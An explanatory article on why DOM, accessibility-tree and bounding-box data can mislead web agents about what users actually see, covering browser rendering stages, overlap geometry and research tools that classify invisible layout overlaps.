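# Why page structure and element geometry can mislead web agents about what users see

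## How a browser draws a page, and what an agent reads along the way

A web agent is a program in which a large language model operates a web browser on someone's behalf. It opens a page, reads it, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and repeats this until the task is done. An agent can look at the screen as a person would, by taking a screenshot. But many agents rely wholly or partly on structural data, meaning other descriptions of the page held by the browser or the website's server. These include a tree of the page's elements, a list of their positions, and the data behind the page.

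Structural data is text, which usually takes a language model less computation to process than an image, and it often identifies things more exactly than an image can. But it does not always match what is on the screen. A button can exist in the page's structure without being visible, or the reverse. This happens because a browser builds the visible page in stages, and most structural data comes from some point before the picture is complete.

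### From HTML to pixels

Suppose a shop's server sends a page with a cookie banner, a heading and a button. In HTML, the language of web page content, it might read:

```html
<div id="cookies">We use cookies. <button>Accept</button></div>
<h1>Garden tools</h1>
<button>Add to basket</button>
```

With it comes one rule in CSS, the language that controls appearance. The rule fixes the banner to the top of the window, 150 pixels tall, with a white background:

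```css
#cookies { position: fixed; top: 0; left: 0; width: 100%;
           height: 150px; background: white; z-index: 10; }
```

The browser first parses the HTML and builds the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of elements and text in memory that scripts can read and change. In an example from *Document Object Model (DOM)*, an entry in MDN's reference guide for web developers, the HTML has an empty body and a script adds a heading to the tree, so the DOM contains a heading that was not in the server's HTML. Many sites do this on a large scale. The HTML and the DOM can differ even without scripts, because the parser repairs faulty HTML without ever raising an error, as Kosaka explains in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)*.

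The DOM of the shop's page contains a heading but not its size. The browser determines the size during style calculation, when it matches CSS rules to elements and gives every node a computed style. The shop's CSS has no rule for the heading, but the heading is still larger than the surrounding text because the browser applies its own default style sheet.

Layout computes each element's size and position from its styles. Grigorik (2014), in *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint*, gives the example of a box half as wide as its parent, which is half as wide as the window. Layout converts the box's width to pixels, giving a quarter of the window's width. On the shop's page, the banner's "100%" width becomes 1,280 pixels if the window is that wide. Because the banner is fixed, layout places the heading and the "Add to basket" button as if the banner did not exist, so the button is roughly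 80 pixels below the top of the window.

This stage produces a second tree, the layout tree, whose contents differ from the DOM's. It omits elements with the CSS setting `display: none` but, as Kosaka notes, keeps those with `visibility: hidden`. It also includes text that a style sheet inserts before or after an element, although that text is not in the DOM.

After working out the size and position of each element, the browser decides what order to paint them in. It paints the banner last because the banner's `z-index` of 10 changes the stacking order, which determines which of several overlapping elements is on top. The banner's white background therefore covers both the heading and the "Add to basket" button. If the browser painted elements in the order they appear in the HTML, the banner would come first, and the heading and button would end up on top of it. This step produces a list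 of drawing instructions, and the browser has not yet filled in any pixels.

During compositing, the browser divides the page into layers, turns each one into pixels separately, and assembles them into a frame for the screen. This saves time because the browser can move layers it has already drawn when someone scrolls a long page. In *RenderingNG architecture*, Harrelson lists twelve stages in Chrome's current engine, compared with the five described above, and adds that scrolling and the animation of visual effects can skip layout and painting. The picture can therefore change while the DOM stays the same.

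Once drawn, the shop's page shows a sentence about cookies, an Accept button and a lot of white space. The heading and "Add to basket" both exist on the page, with sizes and positions, but nobody can see them.

### Where each source of evidence comes from

Each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input, so what an agent reads at one stage cannot include what the browser determines later.

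| Source | Point in the process | What the browser has still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Server response | Before parsing | The DOM itself, then styles, positions and painting |
| DOM | After parsing and any scripts that have run | Styles, positions, paint order |
| Bounding boxes | After layout | What shows inside each rectangle, and which element is on top |
| Accessibility tree | Beside the main sequence, from the DOM and the layout tree | Paint order and the final pixels |
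| Screenshot | After compositing | Nothing, for the area in the picture |

A server response is what the website sends, either HTML or raw data that scripts later turn into page content. A bounding box is the upright rectangle that the browser reports for an element's position and size. On the shop's page, the box for "Add to basket" is accurate, but it doesn't show that the banner is on top of the button.

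In principle, an agent could work out how a page looks from the DOM, style sheets, fonts, images and window size, which together largely determine what the browser draws. But the agent would have to repeat the browser's work, and one that receives only a tree of elements lacks most of these inputs.

As well as drawing the page, browsers build an accessibility tree for assistive technology such as screen readers, which read a page aloud to people who cannot see it. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, each object in the tree has a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state, such as checked or unchecked. *How Chrome Accessibility Works*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the DOM and the layout tree both feed into Chrome's accessibility tree. This makes the tree match the screen better than the DOM does in some ways, since it can include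 text that CSS inserts and it leaves out what `display: none` hides. In other ways it matches less well. For example, a developer can mark part of a page `aria-hidden`, which removes that part from the tree but leaves it visible on the page. None of the differences the document lists between the tree and the DOM concerns one element covering another, so "Add to basket" stays in the tree while the banner covers it.

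The final image omits some of the information held in earlier stages. In *VACP*, a paper on charts and data dashboards, Stähle, Gyarmati and colleagues (2026) point out that the DOM can supply exact numbers and positions for marks that a viewer can only estimate by eye.

### What counts as what the user sees

The standard for comparing these sources is the rendered pixels in the current viewport, the part of the page that fits in the browser window at a given moment. The user doesn't see a paragraph three screens down until they scroll to it. MDN's *Visual viewport* defines what is currently visible more narrowly, which matters on phones, because it excludes the on-screen keyboard and anything outside the area the user has zoomed into.

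A screenshot does not always meet this standard. Playwright, a browser automation toolkit that many agents use, can capture the viewport, a single element, or the full page, including the parts below the viewport. The browser did render everything in a full-page screenshot, but a user would normally see only part of it at a time.

Some users don't see the page at all. *The Accessibility Tree*, by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, describes how a screen reader turns the accessibility tree into speech and can pass the user's clicks back through it. Someone using a screen reader on the shop's page could hear the heading and reach "Add to basket". An agent that reports the button as present would describe that person's experience correctly, but not that of sighted users. "What the user sees" therefore refers to sighted users, and an accessibility tree that differs from the screen is not necessarily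 faulty.

### How agents read and how they act

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sort web agents by what they mainly read. Vision-based agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, the computer-use versions of Claude and Gemini, and Skyvern, work from screenshots. DOM-based agents, such as Browser Use, parse the HTML. Accessibility-tree-based agents, such as the WebSurfer component of Microsoft's AutoGen, get a list of roles and labels. The type of input affects when an agent can learn what is on the page. A vision-based agent has to scroll down and look again before it can choose a button below the visible area, whereas an agent with the whole tree may find the button at once.

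A setting can change what an agent reads. One agent from H Company receives a screenshot by default, a screenshot plus the page's text in a second mode, and text alone in a third. In the text-only mode, it can only read and follow links.

Developers rarely hand over the raw DOM, because it is so long. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, drawing on a year of running such an agent commercially, shows a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML. The accessibility tree covers it in two entries. In the format that Playwright's *Snapshots* documents, the shop's page would come out as something like this:

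```text
- text: We use cookies.
- button "Accept" [ref=e3]
- heading "Garden tools" [level=1] [ref=e4]
- button "Add to basket" [ref=e5]
```

Nothing in those four lines distinguishes the button a user can see from the one they cannot.

An agent uses the codes in brackets to act on elements. To click "Accept", it names `e3`, and the tool finds the element. It can also give a selector, a search pattern such as `#submit` that picks out elements by their identifier, text or type. A vision-based agent names a point on the screen instead. With Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model receives a screenshot and answers with coordinates in that image, for example 512 pixels across and 742 down. Anthropic's separate *Browser use tool*, for work inside web pages, lets the model read the page as text with a reference for every element.

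Some systems combine the screenshot with the DOM. They draw numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the model can answer "click 5". The boxes come from the DOM, so the image the model sees already includes structural data.

When an agent clicks at coordinates, the browser runs a hit test to find which element is at that point. On the shop's page, a click 80 pixels down would land on the banner, as a person's click would.

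In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 40 open-source agents in the versions current on January 1, 2026. Of these, 58% observed the interface through screenshots only, 15% through structure only, and 27% through both. Only 16 of the 40 are web agents, while 17 operate desktop computers and 7 operate phones. Web agents on their own probably rely more on structure than these figures suggest, because screenshots work for almost any program with a display, whereas DOMs are mostly found in browsers.

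Agents also use page structure when they act. Shao and colleagues looked separately at grounding, the step that links an agent's intended action to a particular element or screen position. They found that 38% of the agents get coordinates directly from the screenshot, and another 15% do so with help from text recognition or other detectors. Another 23% rely mainly on accessibility trees and similar interface trees, and the remaining 25% on the DOM, other browser structure or a task-specific method. Up to about half of the agents therefore depend mainly on structure to find their target, more than the 42% that read any structure when they observe the page.

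### Two basic errors

Structural data can mislead an agent by including elements the user cannot see, such as the "Add to basket" button covered by the banner. Kang and colleagues built a test page with a similar case, a button that appears only while the mouse pointer is over a panel. A person has to move the mouse to find it, but an agent that reads the HTML may find it directly.

The structure can also lack something the user can see. Playwright's *Vision Mode* gives the example of a gear icon with no accessible name. The accessibility snapshot does not identify it as the icon that opens the settings, so the agent has to take a screenshot and click at the right coordinates. Larger gaps come from the canvas, an element that scripts draw on directly. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva all work largely this way, according to Vardanyan. The DOM has an entry for the canvas but none for the individual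 things drawn on it, so a chart with a thousand points can appear as one blank rectangle to a program reading the DOM.

An agent's errors depend on which source it reads as well as on the page. If the shop hides its banner with `display: none` after the user clicks "Accept", the DOM still contains the sentence about cookies, but the accessibility tree does not. If a style rule puts the word "Sale" in front of the heading, the accessibility tree can include the word, but the DOM does not. The button under the banner is in both trees and has a bounding box, so an agent that compares these sources will find that they agree.

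## What a bounding box measures, and why overlapping boxes can look fine

A script usually gets an element's bounding box by calling `getBoundingClientRect()`, and an agent's tools can run such a script. The method returns the box's x and y position, its width and height, and the positions of its four edges. All positions are relative to the top left corner of the viewport. The box is an upright rectangle that includes the element's border and its padding, which is the space between the border and the content. In an example from MDN's *Element*, the reference entry for the method, an element is 400 pixels wide and 200 high, with 20 pixels of padding on every side, so its bounding box measures 440 by 240.

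W3C's *CSSOM View Module Level 1*, a draft from the standards body that maintains CSS, defines `getBoundingClientRect()` exactly. The browser starts with the rectangles that another method, `getClientRects()`, would return. There is one for each fragment of the element, meaning each piece that layout has placed separately. Most buttons and paragraphs have one fragment, but a link that runs over two lines has two. `getBoundingClientRect()` returns the smallest upright rectangle that encloses all the non-empty fragments. If an element has no fragments, for example because of `display: none`, the rectangle is all zeros.

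The browser also applies transforms, which are CSS instructions to rotate, scale or shift an element after layout. But no step in the definition trims the rectangle to its visible part or checks whether anything inside it has a colour.

Browsers don't always agree on the fragments. Loirooriol (2026), in *getClientRects() for inline box that contains block-levels*, tested a small page on which an inline element, the kind that normally holds a few words of text, contains three blocks 5, 10 and 15 pixels across. The standard is unclear about this case, and the browser engines returned different lists. Applying W3C's rule to each list gives three very different bounding boxes:

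| Browser engine | Rectangles in the list | Resulting bounding box |
|---|---|---|
| Gecko (Firefox) | 7 | 15 × 30 pixels |
| WebKit (Safari) and Servo | 5 | 0 × 0 pixels |
| Blink (Chrome) | 3 | 1,904 × 30 pixels |

Blink wraps the three blocks in an extra block as wide as the page and includes that block in its list. An agent using Chrome could therefore get a box as wide as the window for content at most 15 pixels wide.

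### Testing whether two boxes overlap

Two boxes overlap if they share some width and some height. For boxes A and B:

```text
shared width  = min(A.right, B.right) - max(A.left, B.left)
shared height = min(A.bottom, B.bottom) - max(A.top, B.top)
shared area   = shared width × shared height if both are above zero, otherwise 0
```

Suppose the "Add to basket" button on the shop's page is 110 pixels wide and 22 tall. It lies entirely within the cookie banner's box, so the shared area is the button's full 2,420 square pixels. This overlap matters because the banner hides the button, but the formula would give the same number if the banner were transparent or the button were on top.

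Many programs need only a yes-or-no test of whether two boxes overlap. *Overlapping elements*, a recipe for the testing tool Cypress, gives a short function that returns "false" if one box is entirely to the left of the other or entirely above it, and "true" otherwise. The function counts boxes that only touch along an edge as overlapping, so it would report every pair of neighbouring cells in a table without gaps. It can also report an element that isn't displayed, because that element's all-zero rectangle is a point in the top left corner of the viewport and touches any header that starts there.

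The area formula gives zero in both cases, but it can still count overlaps too thin to see. Positions can be fractions of a pixel, according to MDN's *Element* entry for `getClientRects()`. If rounding makes two 600-pixel-wide rows overlap by a fiftieth of a pixel, the shared area is 12 square pixels. A practical check therefore needs a minimum width and height as well as a minimum area. It also has to skip pairs in which one element contains the other, since a button normally overlaps the panel it belongs to.

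Game programmers use the same test to find out whether two objects have collided. MDN's *2D collision detection* describes it as checking that there is no gap on any of the four sides. The test is fast because it ignores the objects' real shapes, and LearnOpenGL's *Collision Detection* warns that it can therefore detect collisions between objects that never touched. The equivalent false alarm on a web page is a non-observable overlap, where bounding boxes overlap with no visible effect.

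### Empty space inside the box

Padding is transparent unless the element has a background. Two side-by-side icons, each 24 pixels across with 12 pixels of padding on every side, have boxes 48 pixels across. A designer can move them closer by giving the second icon a negative left margin of 8 pixels. The boxes then overlap in a strip 8 pixels wide and 48 tall, but the icons are still 16 pixels apart. The overlap may still affect clicks, because padding normally responds to them.

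A text element's box also includes empty space above and below the letters. A heading with 40-pixel type and a line height of 60 pixels gets a box 60 pixels tall. In a typical font, roughly the lowest 8 pixels of that box are blank, even below the tails of letters such as "g". If the designer moves the next paragraph up by 6 pixels, the two boxes overlap across the full width of the column. In a 600-pixel column, the overlap covers 3,600 square pixels and contains no letters.

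Measuring the text instead of the element doesn't fully solve this. For text ranges, W3C's *CSSOM View Module* has the browser calculate the rectangle around the text from the font's measurements. The height depends on how far the font extends above and below the baseline, whichever letters are present, so "sun" gets a rectangle as tall as "Jug". For 16-pixel type, that height is often about 18 pixels. If the lines are 16 pixels apart, each line's rectangle overlaps the next by about 2 pixels, although the letters usually don't touch.

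An element's bounding box includes its border, even when the border is the same color as the page. Designers sometimes put a white border around a button on a white page so that the button stays the same size when the border turns blue on selection. If two such buttons overlap by the width of their borders, the overlap is invisible because the browser paints white over white. This is riskier than overlapping transparent padding, since a white border that reached the other button's label would hide part of it.

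Wrappers, the elements developers use only to group other elements, can be almost entirely empty. A site might reserve a wrapper 1,280 pixels wide and 100 tall at the top of the window for notifications. A single 300-by-60-pixel notification in the right-hand corner fills only 14% of it. The rest is transparent, but the wrapper's box overlaps every item in the menu behind it.

An element's bounding box can cover areas where the browser has drawn none of its content. In a typical carousel, several pictures sit in a row inside a frame that shows one at a time. Suppose the frame and each picture are 600 pixels wide, and a sidebar runs from x=620 to x=900. The second picture's box runs from x=600 to x=1,200, so it covers the sidebar's full width. The carousel's CSS includes `overflow: hidden`, so the browser cuts off anything outside the frame, including the second picture. The picture's bounding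 box stays the same because overflow rules affect what the browser paints, not the rectangle it reports.

CSS masks have a similar effect. Castilho (2025) reported a case to WebKit in which a mask on a 64-pixel parent cut off part of a 128-pixel child. Safari's engine drew only a quarter of the child, but clicks anywhere in the full 128-pixel square still reached it. Chrome's and Firefox's engines did not seem to behave this way. In Safari, a test click in the cut-off area would have matched the child's bounding box but not what the user saw.

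### Shapes that do not fill their boxes

A designer can turn a square element into a circle by rounding its corners. The browser then paints the background only within the curve, but the bounding box stays square. Suppose two circles are 100 pixels across, and their boxes start at (0,0) and (80,80). The first box ends at (100,100), so the boxes share a square of 20 by 20 pixels, or 400 square pixels. To see whether the circles touch, compare the distance between their centres with the sum of their radii. The centres are at (50,50) and (130,130), so the distance is:

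```text
√(80² + 80²) ≈ 113 pixels
```

The radii add up to only 100 pixels, so there is a gap of about 13 pixels between the circles. But the first circle still reaches into one corner of the shared square, and the second reaches into the opposite corner. A program that only checked whether each element paints something in the shared area could wrongly conclude that they collide. It would have to check whether they paint the same pixels.

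W3C's *CSS Backgrounds and Borders Module Level 3* requires browsers to limit pointer events, such as clicks, to the area inside an element's rounded edge, but browsers have not always done so. A report in Mozilla Bugzilla, Firefox's public bug tracker, describes a round 100-pixel button in Firefox 34 that responded to clicks in the empty corners of its box.

Rotation makes the box larger than the element. When a rectangle of width w and height h turns by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, its bounding box measures:

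```text
box width  = w × cos θ + h × sin θ
box height = w × sin θ + h × cos θ
```

A 100-pixel square turned by 45 degrees has a bounding box about 141 pixels wide and 141 pixels high. The box has an area of 20,000 square pixels and the square has 10,000, so half of the box is empty. Thin diagonal elements fill much less of their boxes. A line 200 pixels long and 2 pixels thick, such as a connector in a diagram, has a box about 143 pixels on each side when turned by 45 degrees, and fills only 2% of it. Any labels beside the line are likely to be inside its box.

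A second measure, `offsetWidth`, ignores transforms, so it would still give the rotated square's true width of 100 pixels but not its angle. The positions of the square's own four corners would show both. As jgraham (2025) explained to the group that develops CSS, automated testing tools need these corners to click inside transformed elements. Chrome's debugging interface supplies them and Playwright depends on it, but the web standards did not yet offer an equivalent.

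The CSS property `clip-path` can cut an element into almost any shape. Checkout pages often show the buyer's progress as a row of arrows, each with a point on the right and a matching notch on the left. If the arrows are 40 pixels tall with 20-pixel points, and each point fits into the next arrow's notch, neighbouring bounding boxes overlap by 800 square pixels, although the arrows themselves only touch along an edge. A hit test can tell the arrows apart because browsers take the clipped shape into account, as Schulze (2018) found in Firefox, Chrome and WebKit.

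### A link on two lines

Wrapped links are perhaps the most ordinary cause of misleading boxes, since they need no special styling. Suppose that a link begins near the end of a line, from x=220 to x=300, and continues on the next line from x=0 to x=90. Each line is 20 pixels tall. `getClientRects()` returns two rectangles, and `getBoundingClientRect()` returns one around both:

```text
first line:    80 × 20 =  1,600 square pixels
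second line:   90 × 20 =  1,800 square pixels
bounding box: 300 × 40 = 12,000 square pixels
```

The link's text areas cover 3,400 square pixels, or 28% of the bounding box. The rest of the box contains the words before and after the link. If another link runs from x=120 to x=200 on the second line, it lies entirely within the first link's box. A program comparing bounding boxes would then report that one link completely overlaps the other, but a reader would see two separate links in a normal paragraph.

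The box is also a poor guide to where the link begins and where to click it. Its left edge is at x=0, but the first word is at x=220. Stenshorne (2025) raised the same problem when discussing how browsers should report the position of wrapped elements. An agent that clicks the box's centre, 150 pixels across and 20 down, would miss the link, because that point is to the left of the link's text on the first line and to the right of it on the second.

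WebKit's automation software, which lets other programs control a WebKit browser, made this error until 2017. In the bug report *WebDriver*, Garcia Campos (2017) noted that the centre of the bounding box is not always part of the element, which had caused an automated test to fail when it clicked a wrapped link. Garcia Campos changed the software to click the centre of the first rectangle from `getClientRects()`, and the test passed. In the example above, that point would be at x=260 on the first line.

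That method can also fail if the first rectangle is off the screen, a case Tolfsen (2016) raised in *Use of first client rect to determine click coordinates*. Browsers scroll to an element using its whole bounding box, so a later part of the element might be in view while the first is not. A safer approach is to check each rectangle in turn until one is at least partly visible.

### When the drawings overlap but the boxes do not

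Two elements can overlap on screen even when their bounding boxes don't. W3C's *CSS Overflow Module Level 3* (2022) uses the term "ink overflow" for visual effects that extend outside an element's border without affecting layout. Common examples are shadows, outlines, and letters whose strokes extend beyond the space the font reserves for them. `getBoundingClientRect()` doesn't include ink overflow in the rectangle it returns.

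A shadow can be larger than the element that casts it. In one example from W3C's standard for backgrounds and borders, an element has a bounding box of 124 by 124 pixels and a shadow of 204 by 204. The shadow starts 24 pixels in from the element's top left corner, so it extends 104 pixels beyond the right and bottom edges, before counting the blur. A neighbour 50 pixels from either of those edges would be outside the element's box but partly in its shadow. Browsers are supposed to allow this. Talbot's test page, *CSS Background and Borders Test*, checks that shadows take up no space in the layout and can therefore overlap other boxes.

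Overflowing text usually does more harm than a shadow, because it can make both pieces of text unreadable. Suppose a table has two columns, each 100 pixels wide, and the first contains a 160-pixel product code that cannot wrap. The code runs 60 pixels into the second column and prints over its contents. Each column's box is still 100 pixels wide, so the boxes touch but don't overlap. The rectangles around the text itself do overlap, so text ranges are worth checking here even though their height is imprecise.

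The numbers in a list can cause the same problem. MDN's examples for `getClientRects()` show that a list item's rectangle leaves out its number, which the browser draws to the left, so a list whose items start at the right edge of a picture can have all its numbers on top of the picture.

Child elements can also extend outside their parents. When a developer uses absolute positioning to place a child at chosen coordinates, the browser ignores that child when calculating the parent's size. For example, if a 40-pixel-tall "Products" menu opens an absolutely positioned, 200-pixel-tall list of links beneath it, the menu's box stays 40 pixels tall while the list covers the article below. If a parent has only absolutely positioned children and no size of its own, its box can have zero height while its contents fill the window.

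The term "bounding box" makes this mistake easier. MDN's glossary entry *Bounding box* defines it as a rectangle that encloses an element and all its descendants. But MDN states that the rectangles from `getClientRects()` exclude overflowing children, and `getBoundingClientRect()` combines those rectangles. So a program that compares only the menu and the article will find no overlap. It also has to compare the menu's descendants with the article.

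### Coordinates that point to the wrong place

A rectangle can have the right size and still be in the wrong place, because browsers use several coordinate systems. Scrolling usually causes the confusion. `getBoundingClientRect()` returns a rectangle positioned relative to the viewport at the moment of the call, and that rectangle does not update afterwards. Suppose one heading is 100 pixels from the top of the document and another is 400 pixels from the top. A program measures the first, scrolls down by 300 pixels, and measures the second. Both rectangles have a top edge of 100, so the headings appear to overlap. Adding the scroll distance at the time of each measurement gives the headings' positions in the document, which are 300 pixels apart.

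Matching rectangles to a full-page screenshot requires the same correction, because positions in the screenshot are measured from the top of the document. Elements larger than the viewport need a further step. An article 3,000 pixels tall that starts at the top of an 800-pixel window has its centre at 1,500 pixels, below the visible area. To click the article, a program must first crop the rectangle to the part in the viewport, which puts the centre at 400 pixels. Burg (2019), in *Web Automation*, found that the WebDriver standard had omitted this step and that WebKit therefore calculated the wrong point.

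Many pages embed other pages in frames, as when a shop embeds a bank's payment form. Each frame has its own viewport, and a script inside it gets positions relative to the frame. A "Pay" button at (10,10) in a frame whose visible area starts at (400,300) is at (410,310) in the main window. An agent that clicks at (10,10) in the main window will click near the top left corner of the shop's page instead. Burg (2020) reported in *Automation.computeElementLayout should return iframe-relative element rects* that WebKit's automation software gave positions relative to the main page, while other browsers gave them relative to the frame. The standard's explanatory note and its step-by-step instructions did not seem to match. After Burg changed WebKit to follow the other browsers, two existing tests that assumed different coordinates began to fail.

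An agent may also have to convert between bounding box and screenshot coordinates. Bounding boxes use CSS pixels, the units of page layout, and many screens draw each CSS pixel two or more physical pixels wide. The browser reports this number as the device pixel ratio. At a ratio of 2, a button at (400,300) appears at (800,600) in a full-resolution screenshot. Zooming the page to 150% in the browser's menu raises the ratio to 3 and may also change the layout, so the agent has to measure the button again.

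Pinching to zoom on a phone works differently. It magnifies the page without changing the device pixel ratio, and it can leave only part of the normal viewport on the screen. To find a horizontal position in the phone's picture, a program also needs the zoom scale and the distance from the viewport's left edge to the left edge of the visible part:

```text
position in picture = (x - left offset) × zoom scale × device pixel ratio
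```

With a left offset of 100 pixels, a zoom scale of 2 and a device pixel ratio of 3, an element at x=150 appears 300 physical pixels from the left. Vertical positions are calculated the same way, using the top offset.

A program can make every conversion correctly and still get the wrong position if the browser supplies the wrong numbers. WebKit Bugzilla documents a bug of this kind in Safari Technology Preview 33, a 2017 test version of the browser. When someone zoomed in on a page and scrolled down, a blue rectangle that was still entirely visible could get a bounding box with a negative y position, so an agent would have concluded that the top of the rectangle was above the window. WebKit's developers then fixed the code, which had mixed up zoomed and unzoomed coordinates. Safari 10.1.1, the regular version at the time, gave the right position for the same page.

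## How often reported overlaps turn out to be invisible

Software testers encountered non-observable overlaps before web agents did, because they had to check responsive pages, which rearrange themselves to fit different window widths, from phones to desktop monitors. Elements that sit side by side in a wide window may overlap in a narrow one, and few developers have time to look at every width. Researchers therefore wrote programs that compare bounding boxes at many widths, then checked the reports by hand to see which faults were visible.

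### How ReDeCheck finds overlaps

Walsh, Kapfhammer and McMinn tested a program called ReDeCheck on 26 live pages in *Automated Layout Failure Detection for Responsive Web Pages without an Explicit Oracle* (2017). ReDeCheck opens a page in Firefox at widths from 320 to 1,400 pixels. It records the elements' bounding boxes every 60 pixels and at each width where the page's CSS switches to different rules. When the arrangement differs between two neighbouring samples, it tries widths in between to find exactly where the change happens.

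Many overlaps are deliberate, such as a caption on a photograph. ReDeCheck allows for this by comparing the page with itself. An overlap at every width is probably part of the design, but one that appears only when the window narrows is more likely to be a mistake. The program reports three faults of this kind:

- **Element collision:** two elements are separate at one width but overlap at a narrower one.
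- **Element protrusion:** one element is inside another at one width but sticks out of it at a narrower one.
- **Viewport protrusion:** an element sticks out of the page's body, the element that contains all the others, and so usually off the side of the window.

Suppose a page has a 300-pixel-wide search box at the left edge and a 120-pixel-wide "Log in" button at the right edge. They fit side by side in any window at least 420 pixels wide. In narrower windows their boxes overlap, so ReDeCheck reports an element collision at window widths from 320 to 419 pixels. It would report the same collision even if the overlapping part of the search box were only transparent padding.

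ReDeCheck also looks for two faults that need not involve an overlap. In a wrapping failure, an item in a row drops onto a line of its own. In a small-range failure, elements change their arrangement for only a few pixels of width and then change back, often because two CSS rules both apply at a width where the developer wanted only one.

### What people could see

The 26 pages produced 328 reports. Walsh classified each one by hand, and McMinn reviewed the decisions. They counted a report as a true positive if the fault was visible on the page, a non-observable issue if the boxes really did overlap or stick out but nothing looked wrong, and a false positive if they found no problem on the screen or in the DOM. Of the reports, 197 (60%) were true positives, 83 were non-observable issues and 48 were false positives.

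The 60% figure is a poor guide to overlaps because 152 of the 197 true positives were small-range failures, and 147 of those came from one page, AccountKiller. A grid of icons on that page was misaligned at a few widths, and ReDeCheck reported this single fault separately for many pairs of elements. Without those 147 reports, the share of true positives falls to 50 of 181, or 28%. The 197 true positives came from 33 distinct faults.

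Althomali, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2019), in *Automatic Visual Verification of Layout Failures in Responsively Designed Web Pages*, looked only at collisions and the two kinds of protrusion, which had produced all the non-observable issues. They reused the 2017 verdicts but left out one page that they could not reconstruct. Of the remaining 117 reports, from 20 pages, 83 (71%) were non-observable. The earlier figure of 197 of 328 counts the reports that people could see, across all five fault types.

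Althomali, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2021), in *Automated visual classification of DOM-based presentation failure reports for responsive web pages*, added 20 new pages, 13 of them templates for building websites. The table gives the number of reports that were non-observable:

| Report type | First 20 pages | New pages | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element collision | 24 of 31 | 10 of 12 | 34 of 43 (79%) |
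| Element protrusion | 36 of 39 | 51 of 51 | 87 of 90 (97%) |
| Viewport protrusion | 23 of 47 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 57 (44%) |
| Total | 83 of 117 | 63 of 73 | 146 of 190 (77%) |

Element protrusions were almost always invisible. A container often has no visible edge, so nothing looks wrong when its contents extend past it. Walsh and colleagues also found many containers with `overflow: hidden`, which cuts off the part that sticks out. Many of the invisible collisions involved large amounts of transparent padding. Viewport protrusions were visible more often, probably because content past the edge of the window disappears or forces the user to scroll sideways.

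These rates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the invisible share of the 31 collisions on the first pages is about 60% to 89%, but this assumes the collisions were independent. They were not, since 14 of the 24 invisible ones came from two pages, ConsumerReports and Top Documentary Films. Among the new pages, 30 of the 51 element protrusions came from RetailMeNot.

### Making elements transparent to see what changes

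The 2019 study introduced Viser, a program that sorts ReDeCheck's reports automatically, and the 2021 study introduced its successor, Verve. For an element collision, both follow these steps:

1. Set the window to the narrowest width in the report and check that the two boxes really overlap. If they do not, the report is a false positive.
2. Find the area that the boxes share.
3. Make both elements fully transparent and photograph the shared area. Call this picture N, for "neither".
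4. Restore the back element and take a second picture, B.
5. Restore the front element as well and take a third picture, F.
6. Compare the pictures.

The published condition for the last step is:

```text
visible if N ≠ B and N ≠ F, otherwise non-observable
```

If a protrusion meets this condition, the program takes screenshots of the part that sticks out, with and without the protruding element, and counts the fault as visible if the two screenshots differ.

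The programs set an element's opacity to zero instead of removing it, because removal could make the browser lay out the page again and neighbouring elements might move into the gap. Setting `visibility: hidden` would also keep the element's place, but its descendants can override that setting and stay visible, whereas zero opacity hides them too.

The published condition can give the wrong answer because it never compares B with F. If a transparent front element lies over a blue back element on a white page, N is white and B is blue. F is also blue, because the front element adds nothing. N differs from both B and F, so the result is "visible", although a user could not tell that the front element was there.

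The condition can also fail in the opposite direction, which is worse. On the shop's page from the first section, the shared area is the "Add to basket" button. N shows the white page and B shows the button. F is white because the blank part of the cookie banner covers the button. N and F match, so the condition classifies the overlap as "non-observable" even though it hides the button completely.

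Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel solves both problems. An overlap is visible if there is at least one pixel where B differs from N and F differs from B. At that pixel, the back element painted something and the front element changed it. This rule also handles the two circles from the previous section, which reach into opposite corners of their shared square without touching:

| Case, on a white page | Published condition | Pixel-by-pixel rule | What a user sees |
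|---|---|---|---|
| White border over white border | Non-observable | Non-observable | No overlap |
| Red box over blue box | Visible | Visible | An overlap |
| Transparent element over blue box | Visible | Non-observable | No overlap |
| White banner over button | Non-observable | Visible | The button is missing |
| Two circles that do not touch | Visible | Non-observable | No overlap |

The pixel-by-pixel rule can also fail when two solid boxes of the same blue overlap. B and F are then identical, so the rule gives "non-observable" even though the merged shape may look wrong. A fourth picture, with only the front element restored, would show that both boxes had painted the area.

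Althomali and colleagues found that Viser's classifications matched people's for all 7 visible collisions and 22 of the 24 invisible ones. Either cases where the published condition fails were rare on these pages, or Viser does not follow it exactly.

### How closely the programs matched people

Viser matched the human verdict on 102 of the 117 reports (87.2%). Verve matched it on 86.3% of the same reports, although it was better at bringing off-screen elements into view. Viser failed to capture two such elements and classified them as non-observable, which matched the human verdict only by chance.

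Verve also handles wrapping and small-range failures. For small-range failures, it counts the colours in parts of the page and compares the totals with those at slightly narrower and wider windows. Its agreement with people varied by type:

| Report type | First pages | New pages |
|---|---|---|
| Element collision | 93.5% | 100% |
| Element protrusion | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| Viewport protrusion | 83.0% | 80.0% |
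| Wrapping | 78.6% | 35.3%, later 64.7% |
| Small-range | 98.5% | 73.6% |

The 98.5% figure is inflated because the researchers chose the colour thresholds that best matched the human verdicts on those same reports. The figure for wrapping rose from 35.3% to 64.7% after they studied Verve's mistakes on the new pages and changed the program.

For collisions and protrusions, a program that always answered "non-observable" would have matched people's judgments on 71% of the first reports and 86% of the new ones. Verve matched them on 91.8% of the new reports, only four more of the 73. But the program would miss every visible fault, while Verve flagged all 10 on the new pages, with six false alarms. On the first pages, Verve missed 4 of the 34 visible faults.

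In two false alarms, the programs called a report visible because of a change of only two pixels, which the human judges had ignored. Requiring a minimum number of changed pixels would remove such cases, but it could also make the programs miss a thin line that matters.

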